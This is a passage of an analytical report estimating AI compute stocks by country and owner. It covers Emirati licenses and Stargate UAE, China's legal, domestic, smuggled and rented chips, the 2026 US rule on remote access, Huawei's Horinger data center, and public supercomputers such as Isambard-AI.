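Chips for the United Arab Emirates are easier to trace because the United States has required licenses for them. According to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the rules before 2025 required a separate license for each shipment for Microsoft's expansion there, and a license for any chips imported by G42, an Emirati AI company.

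Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. It had also received licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400. The same month, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42.

Planned capacity is much larger. In May 2025 G42 and several American companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. They planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Stargate UAE is part of a proposed five-gigawatt campus. The table converts Microsoft's figures at 0.32 H100e per A100 and the power figures at 830 watts per H100e, the rate for B200s in 72-chip racks.

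| Compute in the Emirates | Status when disclosed | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's existing chips | Running in November 2025 | 7,000 |
| Microsoft's additional chips | Licensed in September 2025 | 19,000 |
| G42's Blackwell chips | Licensed in November 2025 | 88,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Planned for 2026 | 240,000 |
| Stargate UAE, full 1 GW | Announced | 1.2 million |
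| Whole campus, 5 GW | Announced | 6 million |

The rows overlap, since the one gigawatt is part of the five and some of the licensed chips may be for Stargate. If the announced gigawatts include cooling, the last three figures fall by almost 30%. The announced campus is more than 800 times the size of the fleet Microsoft said it was running, though some of the licensed chips have presumably started running since, and Microsoft is not the only company with chips in the country.

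The campus may also take longer than its backers planned. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026, during the war in Iran, that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably would not derail the worldwide buildout.

### The ranking that gave the Emirates 23 million H100e

A ranking of countries that circulated in 2025 listed the Emirates at more than 23 million H100e. That was more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of the year, so the figure cannot have covered only chips in operation and almost certainly counted planned sites. Epoch AI's cluster dataset, the usual basis for such rankings, included both planned and existing clusters. Its existing clusters totaled only a little over 1 million H100e in March 2025.

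Even filled with B200s, the full five-gigawatt campus would hold only about 6 million H100e. For it to hold 23 million, each could use only about 220 watts, roughly a quarter of what a B200 rack needs per H100e. The ranking's figure must also reflect far more efficient future chips, other Emirati projects or a unit conversion error.

The picture is very different when only existing clusters are counted. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* does this and shows all countries outside the United States and China, including the Emirates, with less than 12% of 16-bit capacity combined.

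Counting plans also ranks countries that announce little too low. The Federal Reserve charts existing and planned clusters separately, and leaves China out of the chart of planned clusters because information on its plans is too limited. A combined ranking would count only what China has already built, but would include a campus that the Emirates may finish in the 2030s.

The same mistake can be harder to spot when the total looks plausible. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) covers more than 60 sites that were running or under construction in July 2026. It gives their combined capacity as about 12 million H100e and describes this as 27% of deployed AI compute. That would put deployed compute at 44 million H100e, but the industry had sold only about 33 million by the end of June. About 26 million H100e was running at mid-year, and 27% of that would be 7 million.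 The other 5 million was probably in sites or phases that had not opened yet.

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments increasingly want "compute sovereignty", or control over the computing their countries depend on. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of Oxford distinguish three levels: the country where the chips are, the nationality of the cloud company that runs them, and the nationality of the company that designed them. A country may have control at one level and depend on foreigners at the other two.

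Researchers surveyed the largest public cloud companies' regions (local groups of data centers) and found AI chips in just over 30 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations could rent for AI. In a 2024 paper, the same researchers had divided countries into those with chips suited to training, those with only older chips better suited to running models, and those with none.

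A count of cloud regions shows where a company or a government can rent AI chips locally, but it is a poor measure of how much compute a country has. A region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with 100,000, and private clusters such as Colossus are not counted at all. For this reason, Prabhakar and colleagues warn against treating a general cloud region as a large AI cluster.

The three levels also leave out the user, which matters in both Malaysia and the Emirates:

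| | Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia | Microsoft's chips in the Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Malaysia | United Arab Emirates |
| Company that runs them | Registered in Singapore, ultimate owners unclear | American |
| Chip designer | Nvidia (American) | Nvidia (American) |
| Users | Alibaba and other Chinese companies | Microsoft's cloud customers |

### Does hosting foreign-owned chips give a country power?

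Hosting chips arguably gives a country power, because its government can legally tax a data center on its territory, inspect it, restrict its customers or cut off its electricity. Malaysia used this power when it ordered the operators of its approved projects not to host the blacklisted Megaspeed companies or lease capacity to them. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has also refused to accept US conditions that would bar Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and want democracies to build it while they have the chance. If they are right, a country with the land and electricity for large data centers has something that stronger countries need.

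Others think hosting gives a country little control. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI while the United States and China control most of the infrastructure. Foreign owners decide what their chips run and can stop maintaining or replacing them. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that Vietnam hosts four kinds of activity in the AI supply chain, but its own companies are linked to only one. Switzerland hosts one kind, while Swiss companies are linked to nine. Liu and Turobov argue that neither hosting an activity nor having domestic companies linked to it establishes government control on its own.

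A host can also be easy to replace. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, compared the cost of producing AI compute in 85 countries and found differences of only 12–20%, because chips make up most of the cost and sell at world prices. A country with cheap electricity therefore cannot demand much before buyers go elsewhere. Lokshin concludes that stable rules, reliable contracts and good relations with the buyers matter more.

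Lokshin's result applies best to unbuilt data centers. Once a company has installed billions of dollars of chips, moving them would take months and require another site with enough power. The host's bargaining position is strongest then, but it weakens as the chips age, because replacement chips for Malaysia or the Emirates need American approval or at least American suppliers. Hosting therefore gives a government more power to disrupt other people's use of compute than to secure compute of its own.

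Owning the chips has limits too. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centers as targets. An attack on an American-owned site in Abu Dhabi would destroy American property, but the Emirates would have to deal with it on their territory.

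## China: estimating a stock under export controls

China has the second-largest stock of AI compute, and US export controls make it one of the hardest to count. Nvidia and AMD report their legal sales, but smugglers hide theirs, and Chinese chip designers disclose less than American ones. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which counts by location assign to other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each part separately, mostly for chips sold through 2025:

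| Part of China's compute | H100e, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk is confident in its total of about 2.8 million only to within a factor of ten. A second ChinaTalk analyst got about the same number by working backward from the compute needed to train and run China's models. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, but both estimates are so uncertain that the match could easily be luck.

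### Chips bought legally

The United States has changed its limits on AI chip exports several times, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed new chips for China to fit them. The limits of October 2022 covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the United States ended those sales by setting much stricter limits on arithmetic speed, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

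| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 – October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 – October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 – October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | after October 2023 – April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | about the same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and ChinaTalk had to guess how many went to China. Nvidia made the later chips for the Chinese market, so those figures required less guesswork.

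In April 2025 the United States began requiring a license for the H20. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The open question now is the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a January 2026 licensing change that reopened a way for Nvidia to sell it to China. The change also covers AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews. Exporters have to show that the sales don't reduce supply to American buyers. Chinese customers have to adopt compliance procedures and let an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips.

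ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its total because nobody had confirmed them, but they could change it substantially. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200s in 2026. Those chips would add 3 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China owned or rented.

### Chips made in China

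Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI compute. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C, together about 700,000 H100e. Nine smaller designers add roughly 200,000:

- Alibaba's T-Head: 470,000 chips, or 70,500 H100e
- Cambricon: 170,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e
- Hygon: 160,000 chips, or 27,000 H100e
- Baidu's Kunlunxin: 200,000 chips, or 26,000 H100e
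- Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren: 195,000 chips, or 37,000 H100e

"Domestic" here means designed by a Chinese company. A teardown of the Ascend 910C showed processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI thinks the stockpile was enough for 1–2 million Ascend chips and will run out in 2026.

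Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by asking what memory each type of chip could use. The H100e column is calculated from the chips' rated speeds:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that China can make in volume | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
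| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total at 880,000 H100e, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The ratio reaches only 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

The newer 950 has about half an H100's rated speed, less than the 910C, because Huawei gave it smaller processor dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this because it now depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, so smaller ones waste less of SMIC's output.

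The table also shows that Huawei still depends on foreign memory, which goes into more than 40% of its 2026 compute. The chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 120,000 H100e, equal to 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that a median of 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It puts the compute that China bought legally or made itself at about 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled chips would therefore make up around a third of China's total at the median, a fifth at the bottom of the interval, and more than half at the top.

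The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from chips that investigators or journalists believe someone diverted on the way to a legitimate buyer. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, mostly from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with data centers in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing GPUs are equivalent to about 111,000 H100e.

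Some of these chips may never have reached China, and other smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI adjusts for both. A simplified version, which assumes that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips arrived, is:

- 106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000 from the smaller cases = about 190,000 H100e
- × 80% for errors in the reports = about 150,000 H100e
- ÷ 25%, the share of smuggling that comes to light = about 610,000 H100e

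Epoch AI repeats this calculation many times with different values and gets a median of about 530,000. The detection rate affects the result most, and it is largely a guess, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% possible, and that range alone changes the estimate by a factor of eight.

The second calculation starts from dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and journalists have found dozens of sellers. For 2024 Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 active dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of those ranges is about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. The average is higher because a few dealers sell far more than the rest. One, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for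 chips that buyers import without a dealer. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025.

Epoch AI blends the two results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. This narrows the interval, perhaps too much, because some chips and some news reports appear in both calculations.

### Checking the smuggling estimate

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's estimate for that year is close, at 169,000. The three estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model in its dealer calculation. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk differ more for 2025, with estimates of 480,000 and 312,000 H100e, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells.

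Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls this mismatch consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smugglers have more reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs than to hide the goods from Chinese customs. At the usual server prices, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 95,000 H100e in H100 servers or 170,000 in Blackwell racks. It would buy fewer if the recorded values include the smugglers' markup, since resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. These chips are presumably already counted in the 660,000, so they shouldn't be added to it. The records suggest that smuggling through Malaysia alone was large, but they can't confirm the total.

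Chinese procurement records reveal much less. C4ADS found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure includes power for the rest of each server, it equals about 1 million H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1.8 million if they are Blackwells. It may include chips from 2026, so it does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's median, but it makes the lower half of Epoch AI's interval look less likely.

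### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips abroad instead of importing them. This was generally legal until November 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that there were no caps on these rentals, even for Blackwell chips, and that cloud companies published no figures on them. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what percentage of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

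ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e is therefore the weakest of its four. ChinaTalk added up ranges for known projects, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The most important project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses through Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba have projects in Southeast Asia too. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, also put the rented compute at about 1 million H100e in 2026, according to ServerNews, and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

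ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this compute for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data center. That delay seems unlikely to prevent training, which needs fast links between the chips in a cluster but not between the cluster and the developer. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

The US government was still mapping these rentals in August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. On November 19 a new rule took effect. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its aim as bringing the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The main provisions, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting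 GPU Remote Access* (2026), are:

- **Data centers.** Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule treats Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes the same way.
- **Countries.** Advanced chips now need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company.
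- **Existing services.** Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 300 B200s. The limit covers the combined total of linked data centers, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between sites. Some commercial recommender systems are exempt, which could matter to ByteDance.

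The rule restricts deliveries of chips but does not remove chips already abroad. If Oracle stopped renting chips in Johor to ByteDance, the compute would stay in Malaysia's total and in Oracle's, and only the count of users would change. The forecast of 2.8 million rented H100e came out in October, before the rule, and may now be too high.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Satellite images can show how much of this compute a single Chinese site holds. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

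Three of the four appeared to be running by August 2026. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, cooling fans have colored "ghosts", which indicate that the blades were turning.

To estimate the compute, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also allows for empty racks, because local reports put rack occupancy in the area at about 76%. Under these assumptions, the three buildings use 170 megawatts to run about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100e. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

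That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or between 3% and 13% if Colossus 2's figure is right. Horinger uses a larger share of Colossus 2's IT power, 18%, because its chips are less efficient. It needs about 2,100 watts per H100e, while Colossus 2 needs about 850.

Horinger has also grown slowly. Its first AI building started running 20 months after land clearing began in October 2023, compared with less than eight months for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, when a building with Ascend 950 chips should open.

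Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one of them also Huawei's. Comparing the two countries' largest sites exaggerates the national gap. Colossus 2 is about 14 times as large as Horinger, but only about seven times as much compute is located in the United States as in China.

### What the official totals count

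China's government publishes totals for the country's computing power, but they include computing that isn't for AI. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) describes a national program to put data centers in western China, where energy is cheap. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaflop/s at 32 bits. An H100 does about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s, far more than the AI chips China had. The target covered all computing, and in 2023 China's facilities included 633 large data centers and 14 national supercomputing centers, but only 60 "intelligent computing" centers, the kind meant for AI.

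There is also an official figure for AI alone. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflop/s at the end of 2025. What this means depends on the number format, which the reader did not give:

| If the figure is for | It equals |
|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 0.8 million H100s |
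| 16-bit operations | 1.6 million H100s |
| 32-bit operations | 24 million H100s |

The last reading exceeds all the AI chips sold worldwide by then, so it can't be right. The 16-bit reading seems most likely and is close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk finds inside China. But the official total may include planned, old or idle equipment, and whether it includes smuggled chips is unclear.

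### Why the published shares run from 5% to 15%

Most of the difference between the published shares comes from the parts they include. This table starts from the lowest and adds the missing parts, using a world stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025:

| Part | H100e added | Running total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought legally | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 5–6% |
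| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | 0.66 million | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 0.2 million | 2.0 million | 10% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 3.0 million | 15% |

The first row is Epoch AI's published estimate of the share held by Chinese owners, "just over 5%". The third row is 10%, which matches the estimate from customs and production data for compute located in China. The match is only partial confirmation because the two methods share some inputs, but it shows that 5% by owner and 10% by location do not conflict.

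The last row matches the 15% share that Pilz and colleagues found in their sample of AI clusters, but the match is a coincidence. Their figure covers machines inside China in March 2025 and is based on computing performance at 16-bit precision. China's share of the same sample is only about a tenth when measured in H100e. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese capacity in such cluster data as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems. The 15% share is not necessarily too low, however, since the sample also missed many American chips.

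China's share of the electrical power used for AI would be higher than its share of compute, because its chips need more power for the same arithmetic. If China's chips used 2,100 watts per H100e, as at Horinger, and the rest of the world's used 1,090 watts, as in OpenAI's fleet, 5% of the world's compute would use about 9% of the power. The H20 would raise that share further, since it does 15% of an H100's arithmetic but uses more than 15% of the power. The same chips could therefore account for 5% of the compute and about 11% of the power.

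### The case that the gap is widening

The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's output of compute to fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei is making more chips, but Nvidia's output is growing faster. Nvidia's best chip has about seven times the peak speed of Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to rise to 17.5 in 2027.

More Chinese memory would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it would produce almost 200 times as much compute. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to narrow the HBM gap to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, so it would still produce about 100 times as much compute. Even under an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce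 only 12–18 million H100e in 2030, less than Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026.

The Institute for Progress expects China's total, including smuggled and rented chips, to grow 1.9-fold in a year, from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. Worldwide sales of compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The 4.6 million would be about 11% of a world stock of 42 million, compared with 15% on a similar definition at the end of 2025. The two estimates come from different researchers, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but a fall is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that China's share by owner has been declining.

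Large H200 exports are the most obvious way this could change. Three million of them would add more than three times Huawei's 2026 output.

### The case that the figures understate China

China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, but they are far more useful than 224,000 H100s for generating long answers, because together they read memory about as fast as 1.8 million H100s. Huawei's 950DT can also read memory faster than an H100, and at an assumed price of $20,000 it gives as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output with only Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, compared with about 1% when measured by arithmetic speed.

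Huawei also links more chips together than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and a new system is meant to join 8,192. In the largest systems, however, data moving between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well they work.

For now, however, software probably makes Huawei chips do less work per H100e than Nvidia chips, at least in training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. There are signs of improvement. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.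 Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. The number of chips is plausible, since Horinger alone has more than twice as many.

The quality of Chinese models is weak evidence that Chinese developers have more compute than the estimates show, because developers can save compute through distillation, which is training a model on the output of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress finds that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, while the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes much of China's ability to stay this close to distillation.

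Electricity is China's clearest advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap. Abundant power already lets Huawei run chips that need more than twice as much power per H100e. It could also let China start using chips sooner. If all of China's 2 million H100e had been running at the end of 2025, while other countries' chips took a quarter to install, China would have had about 12% of the world's operating compute instead of 10%.

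There is little sign that this happened. Cottier and Bye assume a four-month delay at Horinger, and about a quarter of the racks in the area are empty. Some of that space may have been empty for lack of chips, in which case more electricity would not have added any compute. If China were suddenly able to buy many more chips, it could install some of them in the idle space without waiting for new buildings.

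## Isambard-AI: the share held by universities and governments

Universities and governments own far less AI compute than companies do, but theirs is easier to count because they usually publish what they bought. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is one of the best-documented examples. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each GH200 combines an ordinary processor with an H100, so the machine has about 5,400 H100e.

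Isambard-AI's 5,448 H100s reach 10.8 exaflop/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) gives over 21 exaflop/s at 8 bits, which must be a sparse rating. Dividing that figure by an H100's dense rate gives about 10,600 H100e, almost twice the actual number.

The site's electricity supply determined the size of Isambard-AI. The university proposed 3,000 chips in July 2023, but the government asked for as many as the 5-megawatt supply could support. The machine cost £225 million to build, plus £75 million in running costs over five years, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. It opened in July 2025.

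| Compared with Isambard-AI | H100e | Times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 51 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | 220 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 320 |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 20 million | 3,700 |
| World stock, September 2026 | about 40 million | 7,300 |

Isambard-AI had about 0.03% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and half that share nine months later. OpenAI's fleet could do a year of Isambard-AI's work in a little over a day. The decline looks much gentler on the TOP500 list, where Isambard-AI fell only from 11th to 15th between November 2025 and November 2026, according to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*.

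### Who gets time on it

Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, a national program that gives researchers and companies free computing time. Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that about three-quarters of the machine's time goes to academic research and the rest to companies, mostly small ones. Oxford researchers, for example, use it to train AI for personalized cancer vaccines.

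UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, awards time in GPU hours. The last column converts the largest award on each route into a number of chips running nonstop.

| Route | For whom | Largest award | Equivalent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and tests | 10,000 GPU hours over 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 over 3 months | 9 |
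| Innovator (closed in January 2026) | Larger projects | 150,000 over 6 months | 34 |
| AI open access call (closed in July 2026) | Projects in priority areas of science | 1.4 million over 6 or 12 months | 160–320 |

DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 with 2.8 million GPU hours, twice the largest award. It used H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. All of Isambard-AI could supply that many hours in about three weeks if every other project stopped.

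Staff review Gateway applications only lightly, and UKRI aims to give successful applicants access within two months. Under UKRI's *AI open access call*, applicants for the larger awards must each review up to five rival proposals, and UKRI rejects the application of anyone who fails to do so on time. UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers and uses a partial lottery when there isn't enough computing time for all the good ones. The government can also pause a project to make room for urgent national work.

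Demand is well above supply. Running nonstop, the machine would provide about 48 million GPU hours a year, and Olson reports that it runs at over 90% of capacity. The government's Sovereign AI fund, which invests in startups and gives them computing time, received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Those hours would fill the whole machine for 17 months. But because the time is free, applicants have little reason to ask for less than they could use, and some would presumably drop out if they had to pay.

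### How the public share fell

In Pilz and colleagues' sample of AI clusters, companies held less than 40% of the computing performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, or 85% if each cluster is rated at its fastest number format. The share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Projects with mixed ownership or funding held the rest.

Epoch AI estimates that compute grew 1.8 times a year in public clusters during this time and 2.7 times a year in private ones. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million, and the hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion.

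The 15% figure is probably far too high for the world as a whole, because governments announce their machines and companies often don't. The sample contained a little over 1 million H100e in March 2025, so the public part was about 160,000. Roughly 7 million H100e were running worldwide at the time. The public share was about 2% if the search found every public cluster, or about 5% if it found only half.

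The ownership estimates for the end of 2025 also suggest that governments and universities hold a small share. Together with most neoclouds and many other businesses, they hold only about 18% of the world's compute.

The 2019 figure has the same problem. Google was already running TPUs then, and the search found very few of them, so companies may have owned well over 40%. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. Pilz and colleagues call the change large and robust, and think their data may understate it.

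### Public machines, running and planned

Most countries' public machines are larger or smaller than Isambard-AI by less than a factor of ten. These are some of the main ones in operation:

| Machine | Country | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | United States | 44,000 |
| JUPITER | Germany | 24,000 |
| Frontier | United States | 15,000 (at 16 bits) |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | 6,100 |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,400 |
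| Zenith | United Kingdom | 3,000–5,000 |

Together they have about 100,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the world stock at the end of 2025. Not all of that is open to academics, since El Capitan is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons. JUPITER uses the same type of chip as Isambard-AI.

The figure for Zenith, at the University of Cambridge, is a rough estimate. *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (insideHPC, 2026) says the investment would increase the center's computing power sixfold. Cambridge's older machine, Dawn, has 1,024 Intel chips that are each a little slower than an H100, so six times its capacity would be about 5,000 H100e. But £36 million would buy only about 3,000 H100e at the price of Nvidia's B200.

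The National AI Research Resource in the United States is harder to put in a table because it spans many machines. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers time on existing government computers, plus cloud credits and other resources donated by companies. Adding its capacity to that of the government's machines would count some chips twice. Europe's "AI factories", supercomputing centers that also offer technical help to startups and researchers, pose a similar problem because some have new machines while others share existing ones.

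The planned machines are much larger:

- **United States.** In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. That is about 250,000 H100e, or half as much if the announcement counted each chip's two dies separately, as Nvidia's chief executive did that month.
- **Europe.** The French company Bull won a €387 million contract for LUMI-AI, according to Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. At the B200's price, that would buy around 30,000 H100e, and probably fewer once storage and networking are paid for.
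- **United Kingdom.** The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* sets aside over £1 billion to make the AI Research Resource 20 times larger by 2030. If the starting point is Isambard-AI, the result would be about 110,000 H100e.

Solstice alone would have more than twice the compute of all six running machines in the table combined, but company funding makes it unclear whether it counts as public. The British plan depends on falling prices. Isambard-AI cost about $55,000 per H100e, including its data center, while the plan allows about $13,000 for each H100e it adds.

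Britain's target of 20-fold growth in five years works out to 1.8-fold a year, the same rate at which public clusters have grown since 2019. Worldwide sales of compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so Britain could meet its target and its public machines' share of the world stock could still fall.

### What academics can get

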